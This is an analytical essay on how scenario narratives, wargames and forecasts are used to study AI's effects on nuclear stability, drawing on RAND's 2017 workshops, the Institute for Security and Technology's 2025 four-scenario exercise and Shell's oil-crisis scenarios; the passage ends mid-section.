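# Scenario planning for AI and nuclear stability: what scenario narratives can and cannot tell policymakers

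## Scenarios, forecasts and nuclear stability

A scenario is a short account of how the present could develop into one particular future. Its author presents that future as possible, without predicting that it will happen. In scenario planning, an organisation writes several scenarios and works out what it would do in each. American analysts first applied the method to nuclear war in the 1950s. Governments and think tanks now use it to consider how artificial intelligence (AI) might make such a war more or less likely.

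Analysts use scenarios to study nuclear stability because the historical record is so thin. Only the United States has used nuclear weapons in war, against Japan in August 1945, and Japan had none. No two nuclear-armed states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so there are no past cases to extrapolate from. AI adds to the uncertainty. Militaries automated parts of nuclear command decades ago, but systems that learn from data, as most current AI does, have no public record in a nuclear crisis. Herman Kahn, the American physicist and strategist who did most to spread the scenario method, wrote in *The Use of Scenarios* (1967) that scenarios can partly make up for a shortage of actual examples by serving as artificial "case histories."

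### One false alarm in five forms

Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* gave the classic definition of scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events" that an analyst constructs with the aim of "focusing attention on causal processes and decision-points" (quoted in Farber and Lakhtakia, *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures*, 2008). The writer has to show how a situation might come about and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

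A scenario about a false missile warning during a crisis over Taiwan might run as follows. China blockades the island, and the United States sends warships to escort merchant vessels. In the second week, an American strike on coastal air defences also destroys a radar that feeds China's missile-warning network. Two days later, the network's software misclassifies sunlight on high cloud as engine flame and reports two missiles rising from the Pacific. Without the radar, the officer on duty cannot check the report, so the officer marks it "probable" and passes it up. China's leaders order their mobile launchers out of garrison as a precaution. American satellites photograph the launchers moving, and analysts conclude that China is preparing to fire.

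The story ends with Washington facing a choice, after several earlier ones: the strike on the radar, the use of the word "probable", and the order to disperse. Kahn and Wiener call such choices "decision-points".

A forecaster would reduce the same material to an event, a date and a probability. An invented example is a 3 per cent chance that, before the end of 2030, a nuclear-armed state's warning system reports a non-existent missile attack during a military confrontation over Taiwan. Once the date has passed, anyone can check whether the event occurred, and after enough forecasts they can score the forecaster, which they can't do with the story. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, a government guide to the method, people who call a statement about the future a scenario usually claim less confidence in it than people who call it a forecast.

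In a wargame, the author writes the scenario up to the alert, and players take over from there. Some play China's leaders and others play America's. They make decisions, and an umpire tells them what happens next. A different group may take the same scenario in another direction. Players also bring knowledge that the author lacks. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program recounts a 1960s crisis exercise about a Soviet invasion of Iran, in which one participant realised that the country had ten times more usable jet fuel than planners had thought, because Iranian households cooked and heated with kerosene, an acceptable substitute.

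A computer simulation replaces the players with rules and numbers. For the Taiwan alarm, a programmer might enter how often each sensor errs, how many minutes a check takes and how readily officers pass on a doubtful report. The programmer would then run the model ten thousand times and count the runs in which the alert reaches the head of state before anyone corrects it. The RAND Corporation, the research organisation where Kahn worked in the 1950s, used both simulation and role-play. According to *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011), computers could cover far more combinations of variables, while role-play let RAND's researchers test the human side of a decision, which formal models handle badly. But in role-play, American players had to guess how officials from another country and culture would think.

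Finally, a military contingency plan is a set of instructions for one side. It would specify which second sensor must confirm an alert, who calls whom, and which units disperse. The events that led to the crisis matter only as a trigger for the plan. Planners still need scenarios to test whether the instructions would work, and *Toward a Calculus of Scenarios* (Builder, 1983) called scenarios an essential element of military planning. Builder was uneasy that planners had no shared way to judge scenarios, and suggested formal rules for diagramming them much as an engineer diagrams a circuit.

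### What makes a scenario good

No such calculus came into general use, but practitioners agree on much of what a scenario is. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) searched the literature for sentences beginning "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", found 405 and kept the 77 that were definitions. From word counts, they concluded that a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future, deals with outside forces that its users do not control, and belongs to a set whose members differ in some meaningful way. Some of this agreement comes from the sample, because most of the texts belong to one tradition, "intuitive logics", which uses plausibility as its measure of rigour. Other schools start from the futures they prefer or think probable.

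Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, a paper on automating the method, list four tests for a single scenario.

- It is plausible if it could happen.
- It is consistent if its parts do not contradict one another. The Taiwan story would fail if the two governments had cut every line of communication and then settled the matter by telephone.
- It is relevant if it bears on a decision that its readers face, so the same story may pass for a defence ministry and fail for a shipping company.
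- It is challenging if it goes against what the organisation already expects.

The scenarios in a set must also differ in structure. Three versions of the Taiwan story that differ only in whether a radar, a satellite or a data link fails are effectively one story. A better set might include the false alarm, a story in which operators catch the error at once, and another in which leaders who have lived through several false alarms dismiss a true one. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program reports that exercises usually have between two and seven scenarios, and writers on the method most often recommend three or four.

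Plausibility is the test that people most often misread. A scenario passes it if a believable chain of causes leads from the present to the end of the story, even if that chain is unlikely to occur. Each new step can make a story more convincing, but it also makes the story less probable, because every step has to happen. Suppose the Taiwan story has six steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance once the steps before it have occurred. No single step looks far-fetched, but the chance of all six happening is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 per cent.

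Kahn understood this arithmetic, since he had worked on calculations for nuclear weapons and, as Farber and Lakhtakia note, written studies of Monte Carlo methods, which estimate probabilities from repeated random trials. He deliberately left probabilities out of his scenarios because, as Millett (2009) explains in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, he wanted hypothetical cases to plan with. Millett adds that Pierre Wack, who later brought scenario planning to the oil company Shell, thought any number would make a scenario look like the statistical forecasts that managers already relied on too much. Kahn also warned against considering only the most likely cases, because "history is likely to write scenarios that most observers would find implausible".

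Still, choosing which scenarios to write involves a rough judgement of probability, which goes unstated when the author gives no numbers. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program points out that any serious use of a scenario presumes that it is likely enough to deserve the effort.

### Deterrence and two kinds of stability

To judge whether an event in a scenario makes war more likely, a writer needs a theory of what restrains nuclear-armed states. That theory is usually deterrence, the use of threats of retaliation to dissuade an attacker. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes how American thinking about deterrence developed. During the Cold War, both superpowers lived with mutual assured destruction, in which an all-out attack by either would bring a reply that destroyed the attacker as well. That threat was poorly suited to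 deterring smaller attacks. If the Soviet Union had invaded western Europe with conventional forces, an American president with no other threat to make would have had to choose between giving way and starting a nuclear war that would destroy both countries. American strategists therefore developed the doctrine of assured retaliation, which promised an appropriate and effective response to any provocation, large or small. The doctrine requires that enough weapons survive an attack to carry out that response, along with the means to order it.

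Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to build up their forces. Crisis stability is the part that concerns striking first during a confrontation. It weakens when leaders start to believe they will lose their weapons if they wait. For example, if a missile in a fixed silo carries ten warheads, an enemy can destroy all ten by using two of its own. This tempts the enemy to strike early and the owner to launch before that happens.

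Arms-race stability concerns the incentive to enlarge or improve forces in peacetime, and a measure that strengthens crisis stability can weaken this kind of stability. In November 2015 Russian television briefly showed a slide for Status-6, a nuclear-powered undersea drone that would carry an enormous thermonuclear warhead across the ocean autonomously. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably conceived it as a last-ditch means of retaliation that American defences could not stop. In that role it makes a crisis more stable, because leaders who are sure they can retaliate have less reason to fire early. But Western observers saw a doomsday weapon, and a government that sees one has a reason to build something in response. Conversely, a treaty that freezes two arsenals restrains the arms race, but if the frozen forces consist of vulnerable silo missiles, each side is still tempted to shoot first.

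Geist and Lohn treat a surprise attack in peacetime separately because it calls for a different remedy. A large, automatic response is the best deterrent to such an attack, but they call the same response "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces to send signals.

### Where AI enters nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people and systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and transmit their orders. The Soviet Union reportedly considered automating the launch decision with a system nicknamed the "Dead Hand", which would have launched the country's surviving missiles if contact with the political leadership failed. According to Geist and Lohn, it instead chose a version called Perimetr, which would pass launch authority to commanders in the field and keep a human in the decision. Discussion of AI in NC3 now centres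 on strategic warning, targeting and decision support.

Strategic warning, strictly speaking, is notice that an opponent is preparing to attack, while tactical warning is the detection of missiles already in flight. AI could help with both by comparing many sources at once. For example, software that checks satellite images, radio traffic and fuel deliveries against years of earlier exercises might identify alarming manoeuvres as routine and give leaders time to wait. But there are few, if any, real cases of one nuclear power preparing for nuclear war with another, which is also why planners write scenarios. Engineers must therefore train the system on tests, exercises and invented data, and it may then report an unfamiliar but harmless event as an attack with unjustified confidence.

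Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and trucks, where they survive by hiding, because accurate weapons had made silos vulnerable. AI used for targeting could make those missiles easier to find by sifting images and sensor data. A state that fears losing its launchers may use them first, even if its opponent could not actually find them. Geist and Lohn suggest that a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. But the ability to watch launchers can also calm a crisis. In the Taiwan story, a Chinese government that could see American missile forces at their normal posture would have had a reason to doubt its own alarm.

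A decision-support AI would advise leaders on escalation but would not be connected to the launchers. If it worked well, it could reduce human error, for instance by reminding China's leaders that they lacked confirmation because the radar was missing. But an opponent might hack it, corrupt its training data or feed it false inputs, and a government might adopt it before anyone understood its limits.

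Geist and Lohn draw these possibilities about targeting and advice from three RAND workshops on the world of 2040, held in May and June 2017 with 15 to 19 participants in each. The workshops collected informed opinion before today's language models existed, and the experts were divided. One group at the second workshop, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on machine-generated fakes, replied that the hiding side could always learn to fool the tracker.

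### From RAND to business and back

The workshops belong to a tradition that goes back at least to the nineteenth century, when Prussian officers trained with formal wargames. RAND, founded in 1946 under contract to the US Air Force, extended such exercises to diplomatic crises. Kahn's scenarios of the 1950s showed the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to nuclear war with the Soviet Union and to different endings. The humorist Leo Rosten suggested the name "scenario", a film term that Hollywood had by then replaced with "screenplay", which he thought undignified. According to Spaniol and Rowland, Kahn adopted "scenario" because he liked its emphasis on making a story. In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn arranged the steps from a minor crisis to all-out war as a ladder and insisted that governments could climb down it as well as up.

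By then Kahn had left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, where two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Wack of Shell, sought him out. Wack's 1972 oil scenarios made the method famous in business. Millett observes that Wilson and Wack described alternative end states, regardless of the steps that led there, whereas Kahn had described the steps. End states may be enough for a company asking what the oil market could look like in thirty years. They are much less useful for a nuclear crisis, because they don't show where anyone could have acted differently.

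Favaro and Kutchesfahani (2021), in *We can't prevent tomorrow's nuclear wars unless we imagine them today*, wrote that the close relationship between foresight and nuclear weapons had ended with the Cold War, and that only a handful of nuclear analysts still used foresight methods. RAND's 2017 workshops were among the early signs that these methods were returning. The first workshop opened with several scenarios, including one in which Pakistan drives back an Indian invasion with tactical nuclear weapons and another in which a collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at its neighbours. The organisers assumed that world politics was easier to foresee than the progress of AI, so they wrote the political events first and asked participants to work out where in each scenario a government would want to use AI.

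## How scenarios about AI and nuclear weapons are built: two examples

For its first workshop, RAND prepared four political scenarios. Two were the wars in South Asia and Korea. In the third, New START, the treaty that then limited American and Russian strategic weapons, collapses and Russia gains a significant advantage by the early 2030s. In the fourth, China gradually reaches parity with both countries. The 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica on 1 May 2017. Before looking for uses of AI, they worked out what forces each country would have, including the sensors and communications that support its missiles. According to Geist and Lohn, the participants assumed future weapons would resemble those already in development, because armed forces buy equipment slowly, whereas software can change fast.

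AI researchers had a larger role in the second workshop, in San Francisco. Seven of its 19 participants described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. At the third, in Arlington, Virginia, RAND asked 15 people, including officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department, how they would handle the problems the earlier groups had raised. They suggested that if an enemy used AI to hunt American missiles, the United States could attack the enemy's sensors and communications rather than the AI itself. They disagreed about how much difference machine-generated fakes would make. Geist and Lohn think this may be because most participants did not know the technical details and most of the AI specialists present worked on policy.

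### One future and three opinions of it

Geist and Lohn considered four paths that AI might take up to 2040 and narrowed them to one, so the workshops did not end in a set of contrasting scenarios. AI could level off once current techniques matured, improve steadily, jump ahead suddenly while remaining worse than humans at some things, or become a superintelligence that people could not match. They dropped the first and last paths because they reasoned that the nuclear balance would hardly change if AI leveled off, and that a superintelligence would either save humanity or destroy it, with or without nuclear weapons. They merged the other two because by 2040 both would have produced systems that far outdo humans at many tasks and still make mistakes.

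Their reason for setting superintelligence aside applies only once a superintelligence exists. In the years before that, a government might fear that a rival was about to build one and consider striking first.

Geist and Lohn sorted the experts into three groups by their opinions about the future that remained. "Complacents" thought that data would be too scarce and the problems too complex for even advanced AI to upset the nuclear balance. "Alarmists" thought that even software that barely worked would frighten opponents, and that it might fail when someone relied on it. "Subversionists" cared most about how easily an opponent could fool the AI, which could help or harm stability. A country that is sure it can hide its missiles from an enemy's software has less reason to fire early, but one that believes it can blind the enemy's warning system might think a surprise attack would succeed.

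The workshops are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how many experts hold each view. Geist and Lohn note that their participants were probably more interested in AI safety than most people in their fields, so the complacent view may have been underrepresented.

### Hunting launchers and advising leaders

Two worked cases take up much of the study. One is about tracking and targeting mobile missile launchers, for which RAND could draw on its own unpublished model. Launchers are hard to target because they keep moving after the last sighting. If a launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour and can go in any direction, after ten minutes it may be anywhere within 5 kilometres, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After two minutes the area is only about 3 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so better image recognition is of limited use if the weapon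 takes ten minutes to arrive.

RAND's model produced similar results. To cover one launcher with Trident missiles that take ten minutes to arrive, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would be enough, and with a flight time of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough. A president could make a much more believable threat with conventional weapons than with nuclear ones, which is why Geist and Lohn find this version so destabilising.

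Working through the numbers narrowed a general worry about AI to a specific event, the arrival of short-range weapons near a country's launchers. Other governments can see that happen and negotiate about it. Geist and Lohn propose verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance away. Without these agreements, the attacker would have a window of only minutes and feel pressure to use it, while the defender would feel pressure to fire first.

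The other example is an AI that advises military commanders. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*, a short version of the study for a general audience, Lohn and Geist (2018) argue that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without directly controlling a weapon. They start with AI's progress in games. DeepMind's AlphaGo had just beaten the world champion at Go, and its developers were moving on to StarCraft, a computer game with armies, supplies and hidden information. According to the RAND study, "it does not seem unreasonable to expect" that by 2040 an AI might play parts of a military wargame better than any human. Commanders who had seen this would probably treat its advice as at least equal to a human adviser's.

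This claim about 2040 has a date, but it can't be scored as a forecast because it gives no probability and "aspects or stages" of a wargame could mean almost anything. Its more important point is that leaders might trust an AI in a nuclear crisis because it had won wargames, even though winning would not show that it could handle one. Some participants were convinced that no one would let a computer influence decisions in such a crisis, while others could easily imagine getting used to it. Opinions seemed to divide by age, though Geist and Lohn offer this only as an anecdote. The idea is still in use. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, begins an essay on overconfidence in nuclear affairs with RAND's adviser of 2040.

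The adviser could also mislead the other side. An enemy might convince itself that the AI would classify a certain pattern of launches as harmless, and attack. At the optimistic end, Geist and Lohn consider a government that shares its adviser's algorithm with its rival, so that both know what would count as a provocation. Miscalculation would then be much harder, but the rival could also go right up to the threshold. The participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely, and a scenario writer can use that observation without choosing a year.

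### Four worlds in 2030

In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reversed RAND's approach, which had started from political events and asked where AI would fit. The Institute's writers, Sylvia Mishra, Philip Reiner and Doug Randall, first decided how far AI had spread and which rules applied to it, then asked participants how the world had got there. The Institute's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes the whole exercise in four pages.

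More than 60 people attended the event in Washington on 10 April 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) names some of them, including the Pentagon's director for NC3, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir.

Participants received a primer beforehand in which Mishra and Reiner restricted the exercise to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and deliberately left out artificial general intelligence and superintelligence (*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, 2025). But they also told participants to picture flexible, "agentic" tools that plan, reason and carry out complex work on their own. Participants could therefore have followed the instructions while imagining systems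 as different as a better radar filter and an autonomous staff officer.

The scenarios are built around two critical uncertainties, open questions that the writers judged important enough to separate one scenario from another. The first is how much the world's NC3 systems will use AI. The second is the state of international norms and agreements on AI, particularly its nuclear uses.

In the AI Stability Zone, AI is deeply integrated into NC3 under strict rules. AI "hallucinations", or confident false outputs, have brought crises over Ukraine and Taiwan close to nuclear use. In response, the United States and China initiate a declaration that every nuclear-armed state signs except Israel and North Korea. North Korea's leader gives similar assurances in a speech. AI combines satellite, radar and cyber intelligence to improve warning, but it is not allowed to alter or recommend target lists,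 and only humans can order a launch. Some strategists doubt that humans would keep control in a crisis that leaves only minutes to decide.

In The AI Arms Race, AI spreads just as fast but without rules. Software revises nuclear target lists as new intelligence arrives, and the humans nominally in charge struggle to keep up. Rivals attack each other's systems and feed them false data. Governments keep their doctrines vague on purpose. The writers conclude that the real danger may be a world in which "no one fully understands how war might begin."

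In Human-Controlled Stability, governments have kept AI out of nuclear decisions and targeting. They use it for logistics, maintenance and other support, and otherwise rely on old hardware with analogue backups. They chose this after AI misclassified objects in military exercises and nearly caused real fighting. The arrangement holds, but each country decides for itself what counts as a "critical function", some continue research in secret, and states that hold back are falling behind rivals that don't.

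In Asymmetric Instability, the United States and China are cautious about AI, while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea use it in early warning and even target selection with few checks. Their systems have already produced false alarms that nearly caused escalation. The cautious powers must either accept that they are vulnerable or join the race.

The document prints no grid. The one below is a reconstruction from the two uncertainties and the scenario texts.

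| | Strong norms | Weak norms |
|---|---|---|
| **Much AI in NC3** | AI Stability Zone | AI Arms Race |
| **Little AI in NC3** | Human-Controlled Stability | Asymmetric Instability (a poor fit, because adoption is uneven) |

A world that really belonged in the bottom right corner would have little AI in any country's NC3 and no agreement to keep it out. Governments might hold back because they distrust the software or because procurement takes too long. Reiner described similar obstacles in his account of the workshop. He reported that acquisitions could not keep up with innovation and that NC3 operators did not want to build in powerful new tools whose data they distrusted. He also expected AI to gradually enter many subsystems, so the empty corner may describe the present better than it describes 2030.

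Leaving the corner empty limits what participants can learn. They can compare the AI Stability Zone with the AI Arms Race to see what norms might do when AI is widespread, but they have no such comparison for a world with little AI. They therefore cannot tell whether Human-Controlled Stability is safe because of its agreements or because it has little AI. There may have been a good reason for the choice, since a quiet world would have given participants less to discuss and uneven adoption is a real possibility. The norms in Asymmetric Instability are also unclear. The United States and China have adopted caution "collaboratively but unilaterally", and it is hard to see how they could have done both.

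### Eighteen questions

Groups examined each world through three functions of NC3: strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting (changing nuclear targets as new intelligence comes in). The document lists 18 questions in three exercises.

In the opening exercise, a group describes its scenario in a sentence and then names the "top 8-10 key decisions or events" that would have to happen between now and 2030 for it to emerge. The group then discusses AI's uses, risks, and opportunities in that world, along with guardrails, unintended consequences, and feedback loops that could make the scenario more likely or more dangerous. In the next exercise, the group answers two questions about each function, such as how AI-driven targeting affects deterrence, and two more about what worries and excites it most. In the last exercise, participants identify which questions most need an answer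 after considering all four worlds.

The list of events is the most demanding part. The texts mostly describe end states, so participants must supply the steps that Kahn cared about. A group working on the AI Stability Zone might begin with a false alarm over Taiwan. An official then leaks it, the American and Chinese leaders speak, their militaries agree on what "human control" means, and Russia, India and Pakistan sign. If the group reaches an event that it can't explain, it has learned something about the scenario that it would not have learned by reading it. A completed list can also supply signposts, observable events that planners choose in advance as signs that the world is moving towards a given scenario.

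The questions do not cover how probable the events are or whether the group thinks its world is possible. They also do not cover which policies would do acceptably in all four worlds, although comparing such policies is one of the main reasons for writing several scenarios.

### What the texts take for granted

The nuclear balance is stable in both scenarios with strong norms and unstable in both where norms are missing or failing. Two of the scenarios have "stability" in their names, which may shape what readers expect. The Institute's scenarios therefore assume from the start that norms determine whether AI's stabilising or destabilising effects prevail. Experts are less sure, and the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* observes that many of the scholars who warn of destabilising effects from AI in nuclear command also see potential stabilising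 ones.

In one possible scenario with strong norms and low stability, every nuclear-armed state has banned AI from NC3 by 2030 and obeys the ban, which does not cover conventional forces. The United States uses AI to follow Chinese launchers from satellites and drones, and has placed conventional missiles within a few minutes' flight of them. During a blockade of Taiwan, a Chinese commander, who uses no AI, as the ban requires, advises firing before the launchers are lost. The AI tracking, the nearby weapons and the pressure to fire first all come from Geist and Lohn's case about mobile launchers.

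Restraint could also preserve the old danger of false alarms. In 1983 a malfunction in the Soviet warning system caused it to report an American attack that wasn't happening. Geist and Lohn think AI might make warning systems more reliable, and a strict ban would rule that out. The opposite combination, weak norms and high stability, is just as easy to imagine. Even without an agreement, each country might have excellent warning software and be able to hide its missiles from other countries' software, so that nobody gains by striking first. If the set had included either of these stories, participants would have had to argue about whether norms produce stability, and under what conditions.

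Near misses also have different effects in different scenarios. In the AI Stability Zone, they frighten governments into cooperating, and in Human-Controlled Stability, they frighten governments into restraint. In Asymmetric Instability, false alarms bring no such change, and the text does not explain why. The difference may depend on who suffers the false alarm, whether the public finds out, or whether the rivals were already talking to each other. A government that wants to learn from near misses would need to know which of these factors matter.

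The writers also named the reckless states. They call Russia, Pakistan and North Korea the "outlier powers" and present the United States and China as responsible. Naming countries makes a scenario concrete and lets specialists apply what they know about them. But in the text, the outliers are motivated only by a search for advantage. In Geist and Lohn's account, Russia turns to new weapons because it fears that American targeting and missile defences will leave it unable to retaliate. On that view, Washington's own plans could help to create the recklessness, but a group that accepts the Institute's division of countries has little reason to ask about those plans.

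The role given to the United States is also debatable, because a scenario in which it adopts AI quickly and others react would have been at least as plausible. Mishra and Reiner quote the 2025 posture statement of US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces. In it, the command promises to keep a human "in the loop" but also says it will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly, and they see steady, perhaps accelerating, integration since then.

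### The request not to "fight the scenario"

The instructions acknowledge that the texts are limited "due to time and classification constraints". They urge participants not to "fight the scenario" and ask them to suspend disbelief "within reason".

Without this request, 60 experts could spend the whole day on whether North Korea would ever give assurances about AI, and never discuss what those assurances would be worth. Hypothetical worlds also let officers with security clearances talk to engineers without discussing real systems. Wargame designers make the same request. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a guide to how professional military games fail, borrows the term "magic circle" for the place and time that a game creates, in which players accept the limits of the rules.

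But Weuve and colleagues also list the scenario among the parts of a game that can go wrong, and they judge a game by whether it meets its objectives. The Institute wanted to start a discussion about managing risks, and the rule against fighting the scenario suits that purpose. The rule is much less suited to testing a claim about what causes stability. Under it, a Russia specialist who thinks Moscow would automate only in response to American deployments is fighting the scenario, and so is a historian who doubts that near misses make governments cooperate. Yet their objections could show that a link in the story is wrong. The words "within reason" leave some room for such objections, and a question about what is missing lets participants raise other uses of AI, but nothing on the list prompts them to dispute the premises.

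Thomas Nagle, a retired US Army strategist, suggests some remedies in War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames*. Organisers can add a phase in which players are expected to object, record the disputes that debate did not settle, and rerun the game from different starting conditions. He adds that an organiser's framing of a problem has more influence when time is short, which is a concern for any one-day event. The Institute could have kept its rule until late afternoon, then asked each group to change one premise, for instance by making the United States the reckless power, and check which of its answers still held.

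The Institute for Security and Technology warns that its scenarios "should not be viewed as fact". This guards against readers mistaking the Ukraine near miss for a real event, but it doesn't caution them against accepting the scenarios' idea that agreements bring stability.

### Findings so far

In December 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* listed as the first of three takeaways from the workshop that "strategic stability hinges on human control, transparency, and shared definitions." Participants may have had their own reasons for believing this, but the workshop adds little evidence for it, because the scenario writers had already made the worlds with human control and transparency stable.

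The other two takeaways concern the present and don't depend on any of the worlds. One is that officials, officers and engineers need wargames designed for AI in NC3 so that they can see how decision-support tools perform under pressure. The other is that no existing framework credibly certifies or verifies AI in military systems, let alone in nuclear command. The participants buy, run and build such systems, which makes them a good source for both takeaways. The Institute's two accounts of the workshop do not report how the groups answered the 18 questions, so an outsider can't trace the takeaways to the scenarios or learn where participants disagreed.

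The Institute then set up four working groups, on competition, global perspectives, technical development and norms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) reports that 83 people attended a joint session in Washington on 11 May 2026. It lists Andrew Lohn, co-author of the RAND study, in the global perspectives group. In the same announcement, the Institute warns of "asymmetric adoption" of AI between nuclear-armed states, the situation at the centre of Asymmetric Instability, and promises final recommendations by late 2026. According to Cortino's *IST at STRATCOM* (2026), the Institute's staff took "emerging findings" to a US Strategic Command symposium in summer 2026.

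## The case for scenarios as preparation

The Institute for Security and Technology's four worlds are weak evidence about what keeps nuclear-armed states at peace. Many planners would reply that scenarios are rehearsals and shouldn't be used as evidence. A government that has worked through a false alarm over Taiwan on paper should recognise one sooner in a real crisis, and it may already have fixed problems the exercise exposed. This preparation can help even if the scenario never happens.

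The case for scenarios starts with how forecasts fail. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, wrote that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often reasonably accurate. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will look much like today, so they can be right for years and then miss the large changes that a company most needs to know about. In 1978, a major oil company with a good reputation for forecasting predicted a range for world oil demand, but by 1984 actual demand was far outside it.

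Nuclear planners also can't wait until they know what kind of world they face, because new forces take so long to build that it may then be too late. In *Lighting the Path Ahead*, a study for the Hudson Institute, Krepinevich points out that decisions the United States makes today will limit the forces it has in the late 2030s and early 2040s.

Scenarios may also make overconfident people less sure of their views. One of the American nuclear experts Scoblic interviewed for *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable* (2023) told him that "nuclear thinking is largely stuck." Nobody can test whether deterrence prevented a nuclear war or the superpowers were just lucky, yet experts argue as if they knew. Scoblic brought some of the experts together to imagine the nuclear dangers of 2043, hoping to show how little anyone knows about those dangers.

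### Shell before the oil crisis

Supporters of the method nearly always cite Shell. In 1967 Wack and his colleague Ted Newland took part in an exercise about the year 2000 at Kahn's Hudson Institute, and by 1971 Shell was trying out its own scenarios. One of the four early scenarios continued existing trends. In the other three, oil-producing countries tripled their tax income from oil, economic growth halved, or coal and nuclear power took part of oil's market. The scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but Shell's top managers did not know what to do with them. Wack decided that he had only put numbers on uncertainties the managers already knew about.

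Wack then looked at what each producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but could not usefully spend all the money it would earn by selling them quickly, so it had a reason to leave oil in the ground. Indonesia needed money badly but lacked Saudi Arabia's reserves. He concluded that no country had both the oil to meet the West's growing demand and a strong motive to pump it.

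In September 1972 his team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supplies were disrupted around 1975, when producers and companies were due to renegotiate prices. The three A scenarios differed in whether companies solved the problem, governments did, or nobody did. In the B family there was somehow enough oil. Wack included them mainly to show managers how much they would have to believe to carry on as before.

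One B scenario, nicknamed "three miracles", shows how this worked. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30 per cent chance of yielding the reserves that the scenario required, but every province had to succeed. If there were only three provinces and their chances were independent, the chance of all three succeeding would be 0.3 cubed, or just under 3 per cent. Producing countries would also have to drain their reserves to suit their customers. And because there would be no spare capacity, supply would have to continue without interruption from war or accident.

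The presentation impressed top managers. They extended scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies, and agreed to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. But in the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. He concluded that a good document would achieve little unless it changed how managers pictured their business.

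For the 1973 scenarios, called "the Rapids", his team dropped the B family and treated the disruption as certain, leaving open only its date, its size and people's reactions. The planners told exploration managers that they would lose most of their concessions, and told refiners and shippers that their industry was about to become a low-growth one. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, about two years earlier than the 1972 scenarios had placed the disruption.

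### What Shell gained

In a book for the fortieth anniversary of its scenarios, Shell (2013) credits them with billions in gains from refineries it sold or chose not to replace. Wack writes that Shell let its national companies make more of their own decisions, which helped it adjust faster than its rivals. Harvard Business Review (2013) more cautiously credits the planners with envisioning the decade's crises "to some extent" and observes that Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction.

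Shell and Wack both had a stake in the story, and neither can show what the company would have done without scenarios. Wack also reports that the embargo itself convinced any managers who still had doubts. So it is hard to separate what Shell did because of the scenarios from what any oil company would have done once prices rose.

Historians disagree about the benefit. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, draws on the company's scenario archives and describes a "mythologization" of the method by Wack's followers. On this account, Shell also used scenarios to persuade. It showed early ones to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, and used later ones to present a bright future for oil when OPEC and environmentalists were calling it a limited resource. BP had also foreseen, in a study, that OPEC might restrict supply. Madureira,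 in a history of the months before the oil shock, gives Shell's planners more credit and names Wack and Newland among three men who had guessed what was coming. The third, the American diplomat James Akins, reached the same conclusion outside Shell.

Shell's later record in Russia may be a better test of preparation, because the scenarios missed important events there. In *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*, Vecchiato (2019) used documents and interviews with managers and outside experts to follow Shell's ventures there from 1994 to 2016. The scenarios had drawn managers' attention to natural gas, pipelines and other ways to transport it, and the Russian government's growing wish to control energy. Vecchiato found that managers who had thought about these issues noticed changes sooner and responded better, even when no scenario had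 included the particular event. In 2009 Shell became the first foreign company to produce and export gas from Russia.

This is what supporters of preparation would expect to find, but the study covers one company in one country, and some of the evidence comes from people who built the scenarios. The result also depends on when the study stops. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Shell announced that it would leave its Russian joint ventures. Vecchiato himself quotes Paul Schoemaker, one of the most cited scholars in the field, as saying that the evidence that scenarios work is anecdotal. The few controlled studies Vecchiato found tested students or experts instead of managers making real investments.

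### Planning for what is possible

The sociologist Lee Clarke calls this approach possibilistic thinking. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) contrasts it with the usual way of assessing risk, in which planners list possible events, estimate the probability and damage of each, and spend money where it reduces the expected loss most. A possibilistic planner starts with the damage and asks what people would need if the event happened.

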